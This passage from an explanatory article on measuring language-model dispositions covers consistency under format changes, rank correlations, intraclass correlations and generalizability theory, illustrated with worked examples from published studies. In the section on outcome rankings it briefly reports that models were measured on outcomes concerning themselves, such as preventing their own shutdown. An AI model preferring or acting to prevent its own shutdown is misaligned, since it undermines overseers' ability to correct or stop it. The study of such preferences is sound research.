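Averaged over both types of question, consistency was 0.407 under changes of option order, 0.799 under changes of labels and 0.808 under changes of layout. The models were less consistent on opinion questions for every kind of change. This makes sense because opinion questions have no correct answer for a model to give in every variant, so a small change can switch its answer when it has almost no preference between the options. Models also differed in which changes affected them most, so Kamal and colleagues advise against giving a model a single robustness score.

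The figures for option order are suspiciously low. On any item, the majority share is at least as large as the share of correct answers, so a value of 0.485 on objective questions implies that the models got fewer than half of them right when the options were reordered. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 67 and 84 percent on two of the same three question sets in tests by Zheng and colleagues.

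The scoring may be responsible for the inconsistency on shuffled options. Kamal and colleagues describe converting new labels back to the original options, so that "1" and "A" could count as the same answer, but it is less clear that they did this for shuffled options. If they compared letters, a model that always chose the same content would have looked inconsistent whenever that content moved to another letter. The other rows are more reliable evidence, and they show that labels and layout matter more than synonyms or spelling.

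Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) found separate evidence that presentation matters by reversing a questionnaire. In *R.U.Psycho?*, they gave three models the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four options each, scored from 0 to 3. They also used a version with the options reversed and renumbered, so that higher numbers meant less depression, and converted those answers back to the usual scale. Each model gave 5,250 responses.

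With the options in their usual order, GPT-4o mini scored in the range for a mild mood disturbance, and a Llama model scored in the range for moderate depression. Both scores fell significantly after the inversion, enough to change the severity category. A Qwen model's score, which had been in the normal range, rose slightly. A tendency to choose later or higher-numbered options would explain both falls, but order and numbering changed together, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered.

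In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) simultaneously varied the task instruction, the questionnaire item, the option symbols and the description of a persona the model was to play. They used five equivalent versions of each, which gives 5⁴ = 625 prompts for each item and persona. They based the versions on published research, except for the persona rewordings, which they wrote themselves. They ran the prompts on 13 small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, using two personality questionnaires with five-point scales.

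The comparison uses probabilities instead of single answers, which avoids a weakness of majority counts. If a small change of wording moves the probability of "agree" from 0.51 to 0.49 on a two-option question, a model at temperature zero switches its answer even though its probabilities have barely changed. The Wasserstein distance, the measure used, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves along the scale. If one prompt puts all the probability on 4 and another puts half on 4 and half on 3, the distance is 0.5.

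On the Big Five questionnaire, the average distance between answers to two equivalent prompts was 0.58 for both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the largest Qwen model, and 1.05 for the smallest Qwen model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or the persona did. One small Llama model's answers barely changed when some prompt components were varied, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to the model failing to process those components.

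The study also compared the effect of switching among five personas with the combined effect of the four neutral components. For a substantial share of items, the neutral components accounted for more than half of the variation that the five factors explained. This is a serious problem for researchers who use small models to simulate people. It is weaker evidence about a model's own dispositions, because the target was the persona and the share depends on how much the five personas differed. The study also didn't vary option order, so it may underestimate the total effect of presentation.

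Larger models give more stable answers, but their answers still vary. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected over two million responses to personality questionnaires from 25 open models for the PERSIST project. They used 250 random question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. A standard deviation of 0.3 is fairly small, since a model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time has exactly that much variation.

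PERSIST reorders the questions but keeps the answer options in the same order. The models answered the questions in a single conversation, so a new order changed which answers came before a given question. This is arguably a change of context, which might change a person's answers too. Answers varied about as much when Tosato and colleagues replaced items such as "Is depressed, blue" with ones written for language models, so the variability does not seem to come from the oddness of asking a model questions meant for humans.

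### Separating the variant from repeated sampling

Many of these studies run each variant once at temperature zero and attribute every change of answer to the variant. This is risky because models accessed over the internet can give different answers to identical prompts even at temperature zero. The problem is worse at higher temperatures. Tosato and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made answers more variable, but they ran that comparison at a temperature of 0.6 with a new question order each time. The extra variation could come from the order, random sampling, or both.

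In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) first tested whether repeating an identical question changed the answer. They asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 yes-or-no questions, in English and Chinese, about ethnic communities that live on both sides of a border. They ran each of the 396 combinations of model, language and question three times at temperature zero. All three answers matched in 331 combinations, or 83.6 percent. The rate was 98.0 percent for GPT-5.1 in English but 71.7 percent for DeepSeek in Chinese.

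Sun and colleagues then tested label order on only the 331 stable questions, changing the instruction from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes". The model kept its answer on 328 of them, or 99.1 percent. Had they included the unstable questions, they might have attributed to label order changes that also occur between identical runs.

The 99.1 percent figure probably overstates stability, because the procedure discards the 65 questions on which the models' answers were least settled and a small change was most likely to matter. The questions also had factual answers, and only two words of the instruction changed. For these reasons, we should not expect the same stability from opinions on a multiple-choice scale.

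One design keeps every question, runs each order several times, and compares agreement within an order with agreement between orders. Suppose a model answers yes 80 percent of the time in one order and 50 percent in the other. Two runs in the first order agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two runs in the second with probability 0.50, for an average of 0.59. Runs from different orders agree with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. The difference of 0.09 is due to the order. With two options, this difference always equals the square of the gap between the two yes rates, here 0.3². If the order has no effect, the difference is zero, however much the model's answers vary from run to run.

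### Consistent items and stable averages

A model that answers "agree" to every statement has a majority share of 1 on every item. It may hold all of those views, or it may have a response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with anything. One result from Schelb and colleagues is hard to interpret for this reason. They asked models whether it is morally permissible to divert a runaway trolley to save lives, whether they would divert it, and whether they would act in an equivalent case with a crashing airplane. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B were consistent across all three questions, and both favored acting in 100 percent of their answers. To find out whether these two models were responding to the dilemma, one would need versions in which the same principle requires the opposite answer.

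A model's overall score can be fairly stable even when its answers to individual items are inconsistent. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model about each of the 62 propositions in a political quiz, using ten similar wordings such as "your opinion" and "your view". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 propositions and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Yet both models' overall scores fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the quiz's map under all ten wordings.

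Averaging over 62 items would divide the standard deviation of the error by about eight if the errors were independent, and most of the contradictions would cancel. They did not cancel completely. Mistral moved from −3.6 to −6.0 on the economic scale when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", so the wording seems to have pushed many items in the same direction. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than the quiz's placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. The averages therefore support a claim about the direction in which these two models leaned on this quiz, but not about how far they leaned.

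## Do models keep their positions relative to one another when the format changes?

A format effect that is the same for every model cancels out when a researcher compares them, as it did for models A and B earlier. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found a shared shift. They had five models choose between countries, for example on which has better vibes, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. Compared with their averages, all five leaned further toward countries of the Global South in the video script and further toward the Global North with no task. This shift would not by itself change which model is the most biased.

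Two kinds of coefficients measure whether models keep their positions. Rank correlations use only the order of the models, while intraclass correlations also use the distances between their scores.

### Comparing rankings

With two formats, a researcher can rank the models in each and compute Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and no models tie, then

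ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau works with pairs of models instead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Both run from −1, when the second ranking reverses the first, to 1, when the two rankings match. Here are four models ranked on caution in three formats:

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
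| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Between formats 2 and 3, the squared rank differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.40. Four of the six pairs of models keep their order and two reverse it, so τ = 2/6 = 0.33. Tau is usually the smaller of the two, which matters when comparing studies that use different coefficients. Tau is also easy to interpret, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that keep their order, here two thirds.

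Kendall's W summarizes any number of formats. If m is the number of formats, R is a model's sum of ranks and R̄ is the average of those sums, then

W = 12 × Σ(R − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

In the example, R̄ is 7.5, the squared deviations add up to 35, and W = 420/540 = 0.78. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses W to check whether rankings of models hold up across different refusal prompts and datasets. It describes a W of 0 as essentially random ranking, but random rankings usually give a higher figure. W depends on the average Spearman correlation r̄ over all pairs of formats:

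W = (1 + (m − 1) × r̄) / m

Random rankings have an average r̄ of 0, so their average W is 1/m. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, therefore compares each W with 20,000 simulated sets of random rankings. A W of 0.51 is almost exactly the chance average with two formats, but about twice the chance average with four. Researchers can avoid this dependence on the number of formats by converting W back to r̄. In the example, r̄ is 0.67, the average of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The formula above understates agreement when models share a rank, so *GYROval* uses a version corrected for ties.

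What W measures also depends on what was ranked. In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025), 11 models each ranked a set of themes 20 times by importance to their own functioning. W across models measures how much the models agree about the themes, and W across one model's 20 trials measures how consistent that model's rankings are. Neither measures the order of the models. For example, every model put agency last in every trial, a perfectly repeatable result that doesn't distinguish the models.

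### A model's place among others and the order of its own traits

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of stability. *Rank-order stability* is the degree to which individuals keep their order on one trait. It is high if Jack values tradition more than Jane does both times they are measured. *Ipsative stability* is the degree to which several traits keep their order within one individual. It is high if Jack values benevolence more than tradition both times.

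A format change can preserve the order of values within each model while changing the order of models on each value, or the reverse. Suppose model A scores 5 on benevolence and 3 on tradition, and model B scores 4 and 2. If a new format gives A scores of 4 and 2 and B scores of 5 and 3, both models still score higher on benevolence than on tradition, but B now scores higher than A on both values. If the new format instead adds 3 points to both models' tradition scores, A still scores higher than B on each value, but both models now score higher on tradition than on benevolence.

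Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, applied both measures to language models. In their main experiments, they gave ChatGPT a questionnaire on ten personal values, with the answer options in 50 random orders. In one experiment, they presented the questions as a chat, a configuration file, Python code, C++ code or LaTeX. Because they had only one model to rank, they treated the 50 answer orders as if they were 50 participants.

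This substitution makes the rank-order results hard to interpret. The ranking of answer orders held only weakly from one text format to another, with an average correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.57 for children aged 10 to 12 over two years. Kovač and colleagues took this as a sign of instability, but a model with perfectly stable values would answer the same way in every order, leaving no differences between orders to rank. They also ranked the text formats and found an average correlation of 0.54 across answer orders. A higher figure would have meant that the text formats changed the model's answers more consistently, which would hardly be evidence of stable values.

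*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by the same group the next year, tested 21 models from six families. The researchers told each model to play a persona, either one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or one of 50 real people. A second copy of the model played a user and started a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the user asked a question from the values questionnaire, with the answer options in random order. The model answered each question separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers correlated the personas' positions on each value between every pair of topics and averaged the results.

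The most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 for Tolkien's characters and 0.50 for the real people. All 21 models scored below the humans, whose stability was 0.57 for the children and 0.66 for the 20-year-olds followed for eight years. The comparison favors the models, since a chat about chess should change a persona's values less than eight years of early adulthood change a person's.

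Kovač and colleagues measured ipsative stability without personas, by correlating each model's profile over the ten values between topics. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct scored 0.84 and Qwen-72B scored 0.73. The chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 0.47, and its base version scored 0.17. Every model with instruction or chat training was more stable than its base version. A high correlation can still come from an order that most models share, as with the academic subjects in Blandfort and Pawar's study.

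When Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct played Tolkien's characters, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to around 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability stayed high. A follow-up analysis confirmed that the personas were drifting toward one profile. Each character still had a consistent order of values, but the characters' orders were becoming more alike, which ipsative stability alone would not have shown.

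The study also tested behavior by letting each persona give a beggar between 0 and 10 coins. The highest rank-order stability for donations was 0.31. Personas that scored higher on benevolence tended to give more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The weak correlation is unsurprising because neither the questionnaire scores nor the donations were very stable.

These rank-order results measure how well one model keeps its characters distinct, not whether models keep their positions relative to one another. The runs without personas could be used to test that by ranking the 21 models on benevolence after each topic and correlating the rankings. The data also cover only models from early 2024 or before.

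An exploratory experiment by Trhlik and colleagues comes closer to answering the question. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics across five contexts, and the researchers scored the texts for six emotions and the Big Five personality traits. The ranking of the models changed with the context for every trait, but the models kept their positions to a moderate degree. Kendall's W averaged 0.66, compared with 0.20 expected by chance, which is equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of a little under 0.6.

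Their results within each model look much more stable overall. Five models chose between 50 outcomes, ranging from gaining $1 to nuclear war, in each of the five contexts. The Spearman correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96. A few extreme outcomes can keep this correlation high, because models will rank nuclear war far below a cure for Alzheimer's disease under nearly any way of asking. Rankings within narrower categories changed more. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation for outcomes that save human lives averaged 0.80 and fell to 0.42 in the worst pair of contexts. For Mistral Small 4, the correlation for outcomes that concerned the model itself, such as preventing its own shutdown, averaged 0.76 and fell to 0.40. Someone claiming that a model objects to shutdown more than to being replaced needs the correlation within that category, because the overall figure mostly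 reflects easier comparisons.

Rank correlations also ignore distances, which can change without altering the ranking. Trhlik and colleagues used the same choices to estimate how much each model valued every outcome. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of the two values was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another.

### Intraclass correlations

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the measured objects, in this case the models. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out the standard forms in 1979 for patients scored by several judges. Here, n models replace the patients and k formats replace the judges, with one score for each combination of model and format.

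The *one-way* form splits each score into two parts:

score = overall average + M + W

M is the model's lasting difference from the overall average, and W is everything that varies within a model. To estimate the two variances, one first computes a mean square between models, MS(models), which is k times the variance of the models' averages. Those averages differ partly because the models differ and partly because some of W survives the averaging. A model's average over k formats contains error with a variance of Var(W)/k, and multiplying by k gives

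expected MS(models) = k × Var(M) + Var(W)

The mean square within models, MS(within), is the average of the variances of each model's scores. Its expected value is Var(W). Subtracting one from the other gives Var(M) = (MS(models) − MS(within))/k, and therefore

ICC, one-way = Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(W)) = (MS(models) − MS(within)) / (MS(models) + (k − 1) × MS(within))

This form suits data in which each model went through its own set of formats, for example results collected from papers that each used a different prompt. If all the models went through the same formats, one can also separate the shift that a format gives every model. The *two-way* forms do this:

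score = overall average + M + S + E

S is the shared shift, and E is what remains, which includes both random variation and any effect that a format has on one model but not on others. The mean square for formats, MS(formats), is n times the variance of the formats' averages, and its expected value is n × Var(S) + Var(E). The residual mean square, MS(residual), estimates Var(E) from what is left after removing both the models' and the formats' averages. The *consistency* form leaves the shared shift out of the error, while the *absolute-agreement* form includes it:

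ICC, consistency = Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(E))

ICC, absolute agreement = Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(S) + Var(E))

Suppose four models score 2, 3, 4 and 5 in format A. Each scores one point higher in format B and one point lower in format C.

| | Format A | Format B | Format C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Model 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

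The models' averages have a variance of 1.67, so MS(models) is 3 × 1.67 = 5. The formats' averages are 3.5, 4.5 and 2.5, with a variance of 1, so MS(formats) is 4 × 1 = 4. The two sets of averages account for all the variation, so MS(residual) is 0. The estimates are Var(M) = 5/3, Var(S) = 4/4 = 1 and Var(E) = 0.

The consistency ICC and all the rank correlations are 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 1.67/(1.67 + 1) = 0.625, because changing the format changes the models' scores but not their relative positions. Model 3 scores from 3 to 5 depending on the format, and a score of 3 in an unspecified format could come from model 1, 2 or 3.

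With MS(within) equal to 1, the one-way ICC is lower still, at (5 − 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.57. This form assumes that the shifts were drawn separately for each model and that some of them widened the gaps between the models' averages, so it subtracts an allowance for that. In this example every model had the same shifts, so the gaps did not widen.

All of these figures describe a score from one format. Averaging over k formats divides the error variances by k, which again gives the Spearman-Brown formula.

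| Form | Shrout and Fleiss's labels | One format | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | ICC(1,1), ICC(1,k) | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Absolute agreement | ICC(2,1), ICC(2,k) | 0.625 | 0.83 |
| Consistency | ICC(3,1), ICC(3,k) | 1 | 1 |

The same twelve scores therefore give coefficients from 0.57 to 1, so readers can't interpret "an ICC of 0.83" without knowing which form the paper used. The consistency form fits a claim that one model is more cautious than another, and the absolute-agreement form fits a claim about how cautious a model is. The averaged versions apply only to scores that are averaged in the same way. If a developer measures a tendency with a single prompt, the single-format coefficient applies.

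The consistency ICC falls below 1 when a format affects models differently. If models 1 and 2 trade scores in format C, so that model 1 gets 2 and model 2 gets 1, the consistency ICC drops to 0.87 and the absolute-agreement ICC to 0.55. The consistency ICC can also fall when the ranking doesn't change. If four models score 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one format and 1, 3, 5 and 7 in another, Spearman's correlation is 1, but the consistency ICC is 0.80 because the second format doubles the gaps between models. Whether the lower ICC should count against a disposition depends on the scales. If one format is a five-point rating and the other a percentage, the gaps aren't comparable, and the rank correlation is the more sensible choice.

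### Reliable scores that move by 20 points

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports ICCs for language models tested in different situations. Four models and two agent frameworks (AutoGen and CAMEL, both running on GPT-4o-mini) took a Big Five questionnaire under neutral conditions and then in 12 situations. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as divorce or unemployment.

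To interpret their ICCs, they use bands that Terry Koo and Mae Li proposed in 2016: below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, and above 0.90 excellent. Whether an ICC is high enough still depends on how the score will be used.

| System | One run, neutral | One run, in a situation | Average of runs, neutral | Average of runs, in a situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
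| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Averaging over five trials raises GPT-4o-mini's reliability under neutral conditions from moderate to excellent, though the model itself has not changed. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.67 for one trial becomes 0.91 for the average of five. The framework around a model also affects reliability, since AutoGen reached 0.93 on single runs with GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.67 alone.

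Each ICC describes one system and seems to measure how closely repeated runs agree under the same conditions. It doesn't compare systems or situations with one another, so a system can have a high ICC even if its scores change a lot between situations. AutoGen's ICC in situations was 0.91, in the excellent band, but its conscientiousness score in several locations was nearly 20 points below its neutral score, on a scale with a maximum of 60.

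Two features of the procedure probably raise these ICCs. Yu and colleagues accepted scores only if the averaged ICC was above 0.8 and otherwise reran the test, so a poor result could hardly have appeared in the table's averaged columns. The situation prompts also included the system's earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers, which may have anchored the new ones. But these prompts told the system to immerse itself in the situation and mentioned that place and event might influence its reactions, so some of the large shifts may show that the systems followed instructions.

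The paper labels its coefficients ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k) but describes them as measures of absolute agreement. In Shrout and Fleiss's scheme, those labels refer to the consistency form. The two forms probably give similar values here, because there is no reason for every score to be higher on the second run than on the first. If the comparison were between formats instead of runs, a reader who mistook a consistency coefficient for one of absolute agreement could miss a shift as large as the one in the worked example.

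The shifts in this study also show why researchers shouldn't compare models tested in different conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest neuroticism score under neutral conditions, at 28.0, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and AutoGen scored no higher than about 33. After the divorce prompt, Claude's score rose by more than 14 points. A table comparing that higher score with Gemini's neutral score would rank the two models in the wrong order, and readers couldn't detect the error from the high ICCs.

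### The same models can look reliable or unreliable

Every ICC between models has the variance between models in its numerator, so it rises when a researcher samples a more varied set of models. The personas in the same study show how large this effect can be. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to have high, medium or low neuroticism, and its scores averaged 55.1, 34.0 and 13.5. Within each setting, the standard deviation was about 2.6 points. If we treat the three settings as three models, the variance between them is about 433 and the error variance about 7, so the ICC is 433/440, or 0.98.

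Three models without personas, spread evenly between 28 and 33, would have a between-model variance of 6.25. Claude, Gemini and AutoGen scored roughly in that range. If the error variance is still 7, the ICC is 6.25/13.25, or 0.47. The questionnaire is as precise as before, but its ICC has fallen from excellent to poor on the Koo and Li bands because the models are more alike.

A reader can make the adjustment for a different set of models if a study reports the total variance of its scores:

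new ICC = 1 − (1 − old ICC) × (old total variance / new total variance)

This assumes that the error is the same size in both sets, which may not be true. Small models are often more sensitive to format than large ones, so adding them to a sample can increase the error as well as the spread. Reporting the standard deviation between models and the error, both in the units of the scale, is more useful than reporting the coefficient alone, because a developer can then judge whether an error of 2.6 points matters for the models being compared.

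Rank correlations depend on the sample in the same way. The nine models that Trhlik and colleagues ranked on emotions and personality were close together, with a median difference of 0.3 percentage points, so a tiny shift between contexts could reorder them. Their W of 0.66 might have been much higher with a more diverse set, even if the contexts had affected each model just as much. The W therefore doesn't show that the contexts changed the models' personalities a great deal, and Trhlik and colleagues describe the differences as real but small. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models toward the two ends of each propensity, and a high coefficient computed on such a set would be a poor guide to how well the method separates ordinary models.

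An ICC can also depend on the size of the dataset. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) encountered this in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, which studies whether typos and missing words disrupt different models in the same way. They wanted to know what share of the variation in responses to corrupted text comes from differences between models. This required measuring how much a single model's response varies when the corruption is redrawn at random.

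An ICC computed from whole-dataset scores depends on the size of the dataset as well as on the models. Each score is an average over many inputs, so most of the random variation from the typos cancels, and more of it cancels in a larger dataset. With 1,379 pairs of sentences, the score moved by about 2.3 percent each time the typos were redrawn, and with ten times as many pairs it would move by about 0.7 percent. If the models differ from one another with a standard deviation of 2.3 percent, the ICC would be 2.3²/(2.3² + 2.3²) = 0.50 on the smaller dataset and 2.3²/(2.3² + 0.7²) = 0.92 on the larger one, even though the models and their responses to typos would be identical.

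Tao and colleagues instead repeatedly corrupt the same input at random and measure how much the response varies. This variation does not shrink as the dataset grows. They then calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in this measure that model identity accounts for. For models that turn sentences into vectors, it was 14 percent when words were missing and 60 percent when characters were wrong. For 18 language models that generate text, the figures were 0.7 and 4.6 percent. Tao and colleagues were interested in low ICCs because they mean that different models respond alike.

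The dataset-level ICC is wrong for their question, as they say, but it can be right for a different one. If a researcher scores models by their average choice over 1,000 gambles, an ICC computed on those averages correctly describes how reliable that 1,000-gamble score is. It becomes misleading when someone quotes it as a fact about the models or compares it with an ICC from a 20-item questionnaire.

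## How much of the variance belongs to the model, and how much to the format?

An intraclass correlation handles one source of error at a time. In a study of caution, the formats, the gambles and the replicates all add error, and a format may change how a model reacts to some gambles but not others. Generalizability theory estimates all these sources of variance from one experiment, then uses the estimates to project how reliable a different experiment would be.

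### Splitting a score into its sources

Suppose ten models face the same 20 gambles in the same four formats, with three replicates of every combination. Because every model meets every gamble in every format, the design is *crossed*. Each score is a sum:

score = overall average + M + F + I + MF + MI + FI + MFI + E

M, F and I are main effects. M is how much more cautious a model is than the average model, F is how much a format raises every model's caution score, and I is how much a gamble (an item) raises it. Combinations of letters are interactions, which cover what the main effects leave unexplained. MF is large when a format makes one model look more cautious but not the others. MI is a model's unusual reaction to one gamble, FI is a format's effect on one gamble for all models, and MFI is a model's reaction to one gamble in one format. E is the variation between replicates.

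If these effects are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores, and each of these variances is a variance component. Without replicates, MFI and E cannot be estimated separately. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has one score for each combination of conditions, so it treats its highest-order interaction as part of the residual.

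The estimates come from mean squares, as they did for the intraclass correlation. Each mean square contains the component it is named after plus others that add noise to it. In this design, the expected values are

expected MS(E) = Var(E)

expected MS(MFI) = Var(E) + 3 × Var(MFI)

expected MS(MF) = Var(E) + 3 × Var(MFI) + 60 × Var(MF)

expected MS(MI) = Var(E) + 3 × Var(MFI) + 12 × Var(MI)

expected MS(M) = Var(E) + 3 × Var(MFI) + 60 × Var(MF) + 12 × Var(MI) + 240 × Var(M)

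Each multiplier is the number of scores that share one value of the effect. A model's reaction to a format, for example, enters 60 scores, because the model faces 20 gambles three times in that format. Subtracting one line from another isolates the components:

Var(MFI) = (MS(MFI) − MS(E)) / 3

Var(MF) = (MS(MF) − MS(MFI)) / 60

Var(M) = (MS(M) − MS(MF) − MS(MI) + MS(MFI)) / 240

The other components follow in the same way. Here is a full set of invented results:

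| Source | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 11,385 | 40 |
| Format | 7,875 | 10 |
| Gamble | 8,235 | 60 |
| Model × format | 1,425 | 20 |
| Model × gamble | 585 | 30 |
| Format × gamble | 675 | 15 |
| Model × format × gamble | 225 | 45 |
| Replicates | 90 | 90 |

For models, the calculation is (11,385 − 1,425 − 585 + 225)/240 = 40.

Subtraction can produce a negative estimate, which is impossible for a variance. This usually means that both the component and the sample are small. The usual remedy is to set the estimate to zero, according to *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from NCME, an association of educational testing researchers. Many researchers now estimate the components by restricted maximum likelihood instead, which searches for the variances that best explain the data. This method gives nearly the same results in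 a complete design and can also handle missing scores.

### Relative error, absolute error and the decision study

A model's *universe score* is its average over all the formats, gambles and replicates that the researcher would accept. It replaces the true score of classical test theory. The model's observed average differs from its universe score because the study sampled only some of those conditions.

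For comparisons between models, only effects that differ between models count as error. Averaging shrinks each one according to how many conditions the average covers. With n(f) formats, n(i) items and n(r) replicates,

relative error = Var(MF)/n(f) + Var(MI)/n(i) + Var(MFI)/(n(f) × n(i)) + Var(E)/(n(f) × n(i) × n(r))

For claims about level, shifts that all models share count as well:

absolute error = relative error + Var(F)/n(f) + Var(I)/n(i) + Var(FI)/(n(f) × n(i))

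The two reliability coefficients use one error each:

G = Var(M) / (Var(M) + relative error)

index of dependability = Var(M) / (Var(M) + absolute error)

In the example, relative error is 5 + 1.5 + 0.56 + 0.38 = 7.44, so G = 40/47.44 = 0.84. Absolute error is 13.1, so the index of dependability is 0.75. When format is the only facet, G equals the consistency form of the ICC, and the index of dependability equals the absolute-agreement form.

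G is also roughly the correlation to expect if another researcher repeated the study with new formats and gambles from the same universe.

A *decision study* puts different numbers of formats, items and replicates into these formulas. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of a writing test in which several raters mark several essays by each person. The variance in people's relative positions due to essay topic is nearly four times the variance due to rater, so a tester with a limited budget should add topics before raters. With three topics and two raters, G is 0.74 and the index of dependability is 0.68.

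With language models, every facet costs the same thing, namely calls to the model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variance lies before anyone spends the main budget. In the caution example, a researcher who can afford 240 answers per model on the 20 gambles has these choices, among others:

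| Formats | Replicates | G | Index of dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

For a fixed number of answers, it is always better to use more formats and fewer replicates of each. The noise between replicates shrinks with the total number of answers, however the researcher divides them, but the effect of formats shrinks only with the number of formats. The pilot still needs some replicates.

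G also depends on which facets the researcher holds fixed. If everyone who relies on the result will use the same four formats, the researcher can treat format as fixed, and G rises from 0.84 to 0.95.

Brennan later called the flaw in studies that include only one condition of a facet, such as one format, the "problem of one". In the example, a researcher who ran one format with 12 replicates would compute a G of 0.94, although the value for new formats is 0.62. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model scores text so consistently that repeated runs give a reliability of 1.000. A design with three phrasings of the instructions still recovers the variance due to phrasing on average, but with so few, any single estimate is imprecise.

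### One set of outcomes in five formats

Published studies disagree about whether language models have coherent preferences. The studies also differ in their models, outcomes and formats, so nobody could tell which difference caused the disagreement. Hung used the same eight models and 15 outcomes throughout and changed only the format, testing five formats with five replicates each.

One format was a forced choice between two described states of the world, and in another the model had to predict such a choice. Two formats were ramps, in which the model could collect points but one option had a stated downside that grew from level to level. The score was the level at which the model stopped taking the points. One ramp described the downside in numbers and the other in words. In the remaining format, the model was asked directly for the rate at which it would trade one outcome for another.

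The analysis needs a score in every cell, and three models gave too many unusable answers to be included. The remaining five were GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Hung's object of measurement was a model's profile over the outcomes, so the signal is the model-by-outcome variance component. A large component would mean that models differ in which outcomes they accept, and that these differences hold in every format.

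| Source | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| Format × outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| Model × format × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Residual, between replicates | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

The table leaves out the model, format and model-by-format components, which Hung's standardization forces to zero, whatever their real size.

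The coefficient for a profile is

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/n(f) + 0.3279/(n(f) × n(r)))

With one format and one replicate, this is 0.0279/0.5521 = 0.051. With five of each, it is 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.0393 + 0.0131) = 0.348. Hung's projections to other designs use the same formula:

| Formats | 1 replicate | 5 replicates | 10 replicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 |
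| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 |

Doubling the replicates from five to ten barely helps. Even with unlimited replicates, five formats would reach only 0.0279/(0.0279 + 0.0393) = 0.42. To find how many formats a target needs, one solves the formula for n(f):

n(f) = G/(1 − G) × (0.1963 + 0.3279/n(r)) / 0.0279

For a G of 0.80, a common target, and five replicates, this gives 4 × 0.2619/0.0279 = 37.5, or 38 formats.

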